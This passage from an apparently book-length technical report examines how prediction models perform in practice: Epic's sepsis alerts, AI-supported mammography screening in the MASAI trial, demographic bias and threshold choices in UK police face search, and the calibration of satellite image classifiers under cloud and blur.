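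Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward, which is more common at large referral hospitals. The first version had shown a similar pattern. In a comparison of nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

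The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. From March to August 2024, the software scored 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, without showing staff the results. The researchers had trained it on about 250,000 of the group's earlier cases, and they checked it against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

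A common way to choose a threshold is to find the score that best balances missed cases against false alarms. Under the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, that score was 9. It caught 82% of cases, and 11.4% of alerts were right. Under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition, only 5.9% of alerts at the balancing threshold were right. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the balancing score rose to 18. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time. On these figures, an alert is worth sending only if a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

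The researchers also repeated Kamran's test for leakage. Against Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. Their discussion reports no significant degradation, but lactate is an important exception because it was the first sign of treatment in nearly half of Kamran's cases. The 0.75 is still far better than the old version's 0.47, and a second measure, focused on how many alerts are right, also improved under the same restriction.

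### Alert fatigue

*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review of 44 studies, defines alert fatigue as responding inadequately to alerts because they are frequent and burdensome. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of encounters, an average of about 250 a day across the nine hospitals over the study period. About 29 of those 250 would have involved sepsis.

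Even this understates the burden, because it counts each patient once. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient whose score stays high can set off repeated alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues counted both ways. They studied 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. They used the second version without local training, at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. When they counted each stay once, 14.5% of alerts were right, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, only 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

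The average also combined age groups with very different results. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of those over 69 scored at or above the threshold, compared with 0.8% of those under 34. But the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the youngest group, compared with 67% in the oldest. A hospital that uses one threshold for everyone will therefore have most of its false alarms among older patients and miss a larger share of sepsis cases among younger ones.

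Many hospitals mute further alerts for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study, although they note that it reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours reduced the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silence the software during the hours when sepsis develops. Their figures come from a model without local training, so muting may reduce the AUROC of a retrained model by less. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should measure accuracy with the muting switched on.

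### When an alert changes the outcome

A great advantage of a silent test is that its alerts cannot affect the patients. Once staff act on alerts, the record no longer shows what would have happened without them. If a patient receives antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis, the alert may have been a false alarm, or the treatment may have worked.

Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would develop the condition without treatment. Staff treat them and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The record now contains 20 true alerts and 80 apparently false ones, so the positive predictive value looks like 20% when it is really 40%. If 10 more cases occur among the 900 patients without alerts, the sensitivity looks like 20 out of 30, or 67%, when it is really 40 out of 50, or 80%. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look worse, and a hospital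 might switch the model off for that reason.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) propose a correction in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint. Write P(D | A) for the share of alerted patients who have the outcome, P(A) for the share of all patients who get an alert, and CE for the change in the overall outcome rate that the model brings about. Then

true positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

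In the example, preventing 20 cases among 1,000 patients makes CE equal to −0.02. The result is 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10, or 40%, as it should be. In the simulations, where the model's real accuracy never changed, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points distorted the apparent sensitivity by about 40% and the apparent positive predictive value by about 65%. The correction removed the distortion, but it requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and doctors decide whom to treat for reasons the record may not contain.

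The error can also go the other way, making an alert look correct when it was wrong. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, which an alert is meant to encourage. An alert could therefore lead staff to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and that patient would be recorded as a case of sepsis. Sepsis that nobody recognises or treats is never counted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results, since staff at all four sites could see the alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all four sites had already been using the old version's alerts, so the comparison cannot show how either version differs from no alerts.

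The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for some patients, chosen at random. Because chance decides who gets an alert, the two groups are otherwise alike on average, and any difference between them beyond random variation comes from the alerts. Ansari and colleagues point out an ethical problem with withholding a tool once staff rely on it, since doing so may put patients at risk. The problem is smaller if researchers run the trial before the tool becomes routine.

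### The MASAI trial

Sweden invites most eligible women to breast screening every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether screening programs could use a risk score to decide which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. At least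 one radiologist read every mammogram, so an examination that the software scored too low lost only its second reading.

The researchers planned a safety check after about 80,000 women had taken part. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI support had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. They called back 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% under standard reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in cancers found was just short of statistical significance, so at that stage the trial showed only that detection had not got worse.

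*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the figures for the full trial as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase. That is roughly 340 cancers in one group and 260 in the other. False positives and unnecessary recalls did not rise significantly, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Giving every mammogram to a single radiologist would have cut the workload by about half.

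Breast screening also lacks complete ground truth. When a radiologist recalls a woman for a suspicious mammogram and surgeons remove a tumour, nobody learns when she would otherwise have noticed it. Nor does anyone do a biopsy to check a mammogram that a radiologist has passed as normal. Randomisation gives the two groups about the same number of hidden cancers at the start, so their cancer rates can be compared fairly even though these questions remain unanswered for each woman. A randomised trial also captures effects that a test on stored images would miss. For example, a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, and any cancers missed for that reason count against the AI group.

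### Cancers between screenings

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. Some are tumours the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the examination. If reading most mammograms only once were dangerous, their rate should rise.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported procedure non-inferior if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on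 this measure. It does not establish that AI-supported reading is better, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference, and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had stayed at the control group's 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers afterwards.

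The benefit of finding the extra cancers depends on how they would have developed undetected. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 would have appeared at a later screening, or later still, or never. Diagnosing a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. Springer Medicine reported that Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, commenting on the early results, raised this concern about the extra in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

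The European panel takes a more favourable view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues add that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those in situ. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75, compared with 89) or large (38, compared with 48), although the researchers present these counts as descriptive. These findings make it less likely that overdiagnosis explains the whole increase. A drop in cancers at the women's next screenings would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the AI-supported readings had found the same tumours earlier.

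### Other populations, scanners and software versions

MASAI tested a single procedure that combined one version of the software, a cut-off score of 10, marks on the images and a group of Swedish radiologists. It did not compare cut-offs or test the marks and scores separately, so it cannot show whether double reading from a score of 9 would have been better, or whether the marks helped more than the scores.

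The procedure may also perform differently elsewhere. Another population may have a different rate of cancer, and another manufacturer's scanner may produce images that shift the scores, much as the Epic thresholds shifted from one hospital to the next. The saving in work depends on how many radiologists already read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme also requires two independent radiologists, but a clinic that uses only one has no second reading to save. The European panel cites two further studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%. These results are encouraging, but neither study was randomised.

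Software updates are a more immediate problem, because they can change which examinations reach the threshold even when the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. Version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. A clinic that upgraded and kept its threshold at 10 would send more of these cancers to a second reader. Its workload might also rise, depending on how many healthy women the new version scored 10.

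The upgrade made almost no difference for interval cancers. The old version scored 45.0% of them at 10, and the new version scored 44.5% at 10. With either version, under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of more than half of the women who later developed these cancers.

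## Police face search in the UK: a threshold raised and lowered again

When UK police search for an unknown suspect by face, a similarity threshold determines whose photographs an investigator sees. In 2024, police chiefs raised that threshold because the software produced false matches more often for some groups than for others. They soon lowered it again because forces were getting fewer leads. Police forces often had no record of which matches were right, so neither side could show what harm the change had done. Hospitals, by contrast, usually find out eventually which patients had sepsis.

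### How a search works

The Police National Database pools intelligence from forces across the UK. It includes about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take of people they detain at a police station. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test results, forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month, using pictures from sources such as CCTV, phones and video doorbells.

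A trained operator submits a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image. The software extracts facial features and compares them with those of the stored photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns a list of candidates, best match first. One setting limits the length of the list, and another, the threshold, removes candidates whose scores are too low. If no photograph scores high enough, the list is empty.

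The operator compares the remaining faces by eye and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who reviews it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. Officially, a match is intelligence, not evidence. A false positive can still make someone a suspect when their only connection to the case is an old custody photograph.

### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The test used pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, whose ethnicity, sex and age were known. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

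In 3,513 searches, the collection included a custody-style photograph of the person in the probe image. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned the right person. With no threshold, the software put the right photograph first in all but three of them.

In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left that person's photograph out of the database, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold. It differs from the share of matches that are wrong because it covers only searches for people who are not in the database.

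The table gives both rates in per cent. Every row after the first is a false positive rate.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
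| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures usually quoted from the test (5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white people) are correct, but they apply only at a threshold of 0.8. The laboratory compared the groups at that threshold because the differences between them were large enough to measure. At 0.85, the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

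The figure for Black people combines rates of 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At the same threshold, the rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The gap between white people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the 0.04% figure is as large as the figure itself, as would happen if one person's photographs had caused every error. The test included only 60 Black women, and their rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

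### One threshold, unequal errors

Whether a higher threshold appears to make the bias worse depends on how the bias is measured. The false positive rate for Black women is about 5 times the rate for white women at a threshold of 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and almost 100 times at 0.80, but the difference between the two rates shrinks from 57 percentage points to 35 and then to 10. The difference is the better guide to how many people come under suspicion by mistake.

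A very strict threshold removes the false positives, but the software then misses people from some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.90, it returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. A miss may leave a crime unsolved, while a false positive may send officers to the home of someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

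The mix of people police search for also affects who appears on the lists. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory adjusted the mix to match arrest figures. The laboratory concludes that the choice of probe images can matter more than the software's bias. But Black women accounted for only 1% of those arrests, so their share of the false candidates was still about nine times their share of the searches. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates.

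### Raised, then lowered

The Home Office published these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstruct the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, chiefs learned of a laboratory review that had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

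The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, gives slightly different dates. It found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing because the regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

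The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office does state that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches for people in the collection. The laboratory measured this rate as 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85. The police were therefore probably using a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large.

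### What the fall in leads can show

The forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little of use. This is a serious objection, because a missed match can leave a dangerous offender unidentified, but so is the critics' objection about bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to those who accept racial and gender bias. The council accepts in its own documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias and that it harmed operations, which supports part of each argument.

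But the 56% and 14% figures give the share of searches that returned at least one candidate, right or wrong, so the fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost. A looser threshold increases that share even if every extra candidate is wrong, and with no threshold, practically every search would count as producing a lead.

The laboratory's figures suggest that many of the lost leads were false. Suppose its true positive rates held for real police images, and the higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90. At least 92% of searches for people in the database would still have returned the right person. Since only 14% of all searches returned anyone at the higher threshold, at most about 15% could have been for people in the database. At the lower threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned candidates, so at least 41 of those 56 would have returned only wrong ones.

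However, the faces in the test images were in focus and mostly well posed, and real images are often much worse. Correct matches from blurred CCTV pictures could get low scores. Suppose that 50 of the 56 searches had found the right person and the higher threshold kept only 13 of those. Police would then have lost 37 correct leads per 100 searches. Both accounts fit the published figures.

The police also search about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory did, which makes it much more likely that some innocent person's photograph will resemble the probe image. The arrest figures the laboratory cites include about 68 white men for every Black woman, while the test used equal numbers of each. If the police database resembles the arrest figures, searches for white men have far more potential lookalikes than they did in the test, so the gap between groups may be narrower in practice.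 The laboratory's percentages are good for comparing how the software performs on different groups, but they don't estimate how often police searches go wrong.

The police could have settled much of this dispute by checking a sample of results. Every candidate above the higher threshold is also above the lower one, so the dispute is about the 42 in every 100 searches that returned candidates only at the lower threshold. Following up a random sample of a few hundred of these would have shown roughly how many led to the right person. The police could also have run images from solved cases at both thresholds.

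Biometric Update quotes the inspectorate's November 2026 review as finding that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used face searches or what the searches contributed to investigations.

Counts of people identified come closer to measuring usefulness. According to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), a former detective obtained figures showing that the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 people from 17,760 images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, about a fifth, and people made the rest. But identifications can be wrong, and these figures do not compare one threshold with another.

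### Human review as a safeguard

The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that trained people check every match. If they reliably reject false candidates, a low threshold does little harm beyond taking up their time. The laboratory did not test whether they do, because its study did not cover human review.

Review may not be enough. The software selects candidates because they look like the suspect, so the false ones are likely to include strong resemblances. The operator also judges the same two pictures that the software compared, so the review adds no new evidence, much like the automated appeal in Meta's hospital video case. Checking where a candidate was at the time of the crime is a better safeguard because it can expose a mistake that the pictures would not reveal.

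An article in Policing Insight defends facial recognition by arguing that human observers make far more mistakes at such tasks than algorithms do. If that is true, it supports using the software, but it is also a reason to expect less from the people who check its results.

Even good reviewers may leave the inequality in place. Suppose they reject nine out of ten false candidates from every group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women would fall from 9.9% to about 1%, and the rate for white women from 0.1% to 0.01%. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be almost 100 times the rate for white women. To remove the difference, reviewers would have to be better at spotting false matches in the groups where the software makes more of them.

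HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not. Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the database, about 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, Biometric Update reported. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence, which it does not.

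Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records, which could show how well the reviews work. LBC reported that of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete returns or none. Inspectors also found that the searches included custody photographs police should already have deleted. Keeping these photographs needlessly exposes more people to false matches.

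### Wrongful arrests

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. The absence of reports is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the forces recorded so little. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of any known harm to an individual was "more by luck than design".

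The case of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, became public in 2026. Police arrested him at home after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to CCTV footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, the New Statesman reported. Choudhury said he had never been to the city. Police held him for nine hours, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which lists the case as a wrongful arrest. Police might have avoided the arrest if they had checked his whereabouts first.

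Some forces also search their own local databases, so the case alone does not show that the lower national threshold was to blame. The inspectorate could not be certain whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The current software, made by Cognitec, dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

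The laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same pictures of 401 people. The new algorithm's scores use a different scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores, such as 3,500, therefore separated all correct matches from all false ones in every group.

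Differences between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the variation across the six ethnicity and sex groups was not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software returned the right person in 90% of searches for Black women and 95% for Black men, and this difference was statistically significant. The Home Office's claim that the new algorithm has no statistically significant bias is therefore true only at suitable thresholds.

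The perfect range may also not hold in police use. Poor images can lower the scores of correct matches, and a database of 19 million photographs will probably contain closer lookalikes than one of 180,000. Either could close the gap between 3,051 and 3,981, and police would again have to choose between missing suspects and listing innocent people. The new algorithm is much better on this test, but its threshold still needs checking on real CCTV images and a database of realistic size.

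The Home Office had expected the new algorithm to enter service in 2026. In November, the inspectorate's report recommended that the new national system be in place by December 2027. Big Brother Watch said police were still using the old algorithm at "biased settings". Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Home Office and the police chiefs told the ICO they were responding to the bias with more training, oversight reporting and equality assessments until the replacement arrives.

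The ICO's audits found weaknesses in that oversight. The ICO gave Greater Manchester Police only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the national database. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reported that the ICO rated the Metropolitan Police's overall data protection arrangements as reasonable but made three urgent recommendations, all about retrospective searches.

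The government plans to regulate police facial recognition through its Police Reform Bill. The inspectorate wants the police chiefs' council to decide by the end of 2027 what forces must record about their searches, including the data needed to assess the outcomes.

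## Satellite image models: confident errors under cloud and blur

The police laboratory test used mostly clear pictures, so its results cannot show how the scores change when the pictures get worse. This is easier to study with satellite images, because researchers can add cloud or blur to a picture whose correct label they already know. Doing so creates a distribution shift whose kind and strength they control.

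In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a model trained on summer images is applied to snowy ones. In a label shift, which Elkan's base-rate correction covers, only the proportions of the classes change. The right answer for a given input can also change, for instance when a mapping agency redefines what counts as forest.

### Sixteen models under cloud, noise and blur

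Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and used clean images to train a simple classifier on each one's output. In each of four tasks, the classifiers had to identify which of 10 to 45 kinds of scene or land an image showed. The confidence score was the softmax score of the chosen class.

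The researchers then damaged the test images in three ways, at five levels of severity. Artificial cloud and shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at the mildest level and the whole image at the most severe. Sensor noise made the images grainier, and motion blur smeared them over 3 to 21 pixels. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, so 0.40 means a gap of 40 percentage points.

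| Images | Accuracy, all 16 models | Calibration error, satellite-trained | Calibration error, photo-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

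Almost all of the calibration error on damaged images was overconfidence, and tests on clean images did little to predict it. Swin-Tiny, which was trained on photos, had the highest calibration error of the 16 models on clean images (0.064) but the lowest under cloud at severity 3 (0.09). TerraMind, which was trained on satellite images, went from 0.027 to 0.51. Developers normally test on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers presenting general-purpose satellite models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

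The damage to the images is artificial, and some of it is extreme. When cloud covers the whole image, even a good model may be unable to tell what is underneath, but it should not be highly confident in its answer. Real shifts can also be milder. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date, on which models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance.

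Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite-trained models became more overconfident because their internal representations of an image changed less when the image was damaged, which gave the classifier on top less signal to lower its confidence. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, their representations averaged 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the photo-trained models. The evidence is correlational, and the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training methods. The representations of one satellite-trained model, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all by one measure.

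### Excess area under the risk–coverage curve

A gate can work with overconfident scores as long as wrong answers still score lower than right ones. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold loosens from its strictest setting. An ideal gate would accept every right answer before any wrong one. The excess area is the real gate's selective risk minus the ideal gate's, averaged over all coverages. On clean images it was 0.038, so accepted outputs were wrong 3.8 percentage points more often, on average, than with an ideal gate. It rose to 0.187 under cloud at severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5.

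Part of that rise occurs because the models make more mistakes, so a bad order can do more harm. For comparison, a gate that accepts outputs in random order has a selective risk of 1 − *a* at every coverage, where *a* is the model's accuracy. The ideal gate has zero risk up to coverage *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. Averaging the difference over all coverages gives the random gate an excess area of −*a* ln *a*.

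| Images | Excess area, models | Excess area, random order | Models as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.15 | 26% |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.148 | 0.35 | 42% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 | 71% |

The values in the random column are slightly too high because they use the average accuracy of all 16 models, so the true shares are probably somewhat larger. On these figures, the order got much worse, but the scores were still fairly informative under moderate cloud. The formula also explains why the excess area for sensor noise falls again at high severities. Once accuracy drops below about 37%, the excess area shrinks even for a random order, so the fall does not mean that the scores improved.

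Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves when a gate withholds the least confident 10% of outputs. The gain among the remaining outputs shrank towards zero as the damage increased. Some of this was unavoidable, because the largest possible gain is smaller when accuracy is lower to begin with. Even if every withheld output is wrong, withholding 10% raises accuracy by only 9.3 percentage points from 84%, 3.8 from 34% and 1.7 from 15%.

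The gain fell slightly below zero for the untrained baseline under cloud, and for OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base under sensor noise, so the outputs with the lowest scores were right more often than the ones the gate kept. Because accuracy was close to guessing, these small negative figures may be partly due to chance, but a gate that does no better than rejecting outputs at random is still useless.

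A confidence threshold removes errors only if they score lower than correct answers, and many errors on the damaged test images did not. On average, for about 10% of these images, the model gave a wrong answer with a score above 0.9 and its internal representation had moved by more than the median amount. The share was 14% for satellite-trained models and 6% for photo-trained ones. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these errors.

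### Ten predictions in the wrong order

Developers could try to fix this by correcting the scores. Suppose a model classifies ten cloudy images and gets five right. The developers label some other cloudy images and use them to fit a correction that lowers the scores but keeps their order.

| Original score | Recalibrated score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.66 | wrong |
| 0.98 | 0.63 | right |
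| 0.96 | 0.60 | right |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | wrong |
| 0.93 | 0.54 | right |
| 0.89 | 0.46 | wrong |
| 0.86 | 0.43 | right |
| 0.82 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 0.77 | 0.37 | right |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | wrong |

With the original scores and a threshold of 0.9, the gate accepts five outputs. Their average score is 0.96, which suggests an error rate of 4%, but two of the five are wrong. The recalibrated scores match the actual accuracy much better. The top five average 0.60, and three are right; the bottom five average 0.40, and two are right. But with a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores, the gate accepts the same five outputs, including the two errors. No threshold on either set of scores gets the error rate among accepted outputs below one in three, although an ideal gate would accept only the five correct outputs.

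The correction is still useful if the developers keep the threshold at 0.9, because the gate then blocks everything, which is better than acting on answers that are wrong 40% of the time. But the correction cannot pick out the five right answers.

Temperature scaling, the fix described earlier, always preserves the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes. With three or more, it can occasionally swap two cases, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs score 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling and 0.411 and 0.428 after. They show that such swaps happen only when the raw numbers are finely balanced, and conclude that the effect on a gate is small.

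In the satellite study, temperature scaling did not even correct the averages. The researchers fitted it on 400 clean images per task, because developers usually have no damaged images in advance. Under cloud at severity 3, the calibration error of the satellite-trained models went from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of Swin-Tiny rose by 0.07. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

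### What separates a real gate from a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot trace a gate's shortfall to five sources, each of which calls for a different remedy, and a bad order is only one of them. In experiments that varied several of these sources in turn, larger networks came closer to the ideal gate than a small one did. The shortfall was bigger on the images that human labellers disagreed about most, and a better model cannot remove that part. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the excess area almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging can reorder the cases. The shortfall grew as the researchers corrupted photographs more heavily, and it also appeared when a cancer detector was given slides from a different hospital system.

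Rabanser and Papernot put distribution shift in a leftover category, but in satellite images it also contributes to the other sources of error they list. A thick cloud hides the ground, which makes the image ambiguous. A thin cloud may leave enough detail for a person but not for a model that wasn't trained on hazy images, so the weakness lies in the model. If the model's confidence also stays high, ranking images by confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones less well. Training on more hazy images could help with the model's weakness and the ranking, but not with ground hidden by thick cloud.

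They also try to quantify the list with a formula in which the shortfall is at most the sum of its sources. As published, the formula fails on a simple case. Suppose a model always answers yes, yes is right 30% of the time, and a gate accepts a fifth of the model's answers. The gate's accuracy is 30%, and an ideal gate's would be 100%, so the shortfall is 70 points. Ambiguity accounts for 30 of them, because even the better answer, no, is wrong 30% of the time. The model's poor choice should account for the other 40, but the published definition of that term gives zero. The list is still a good guide to what to fix, but it doesn't show precisely how much each fix would help.

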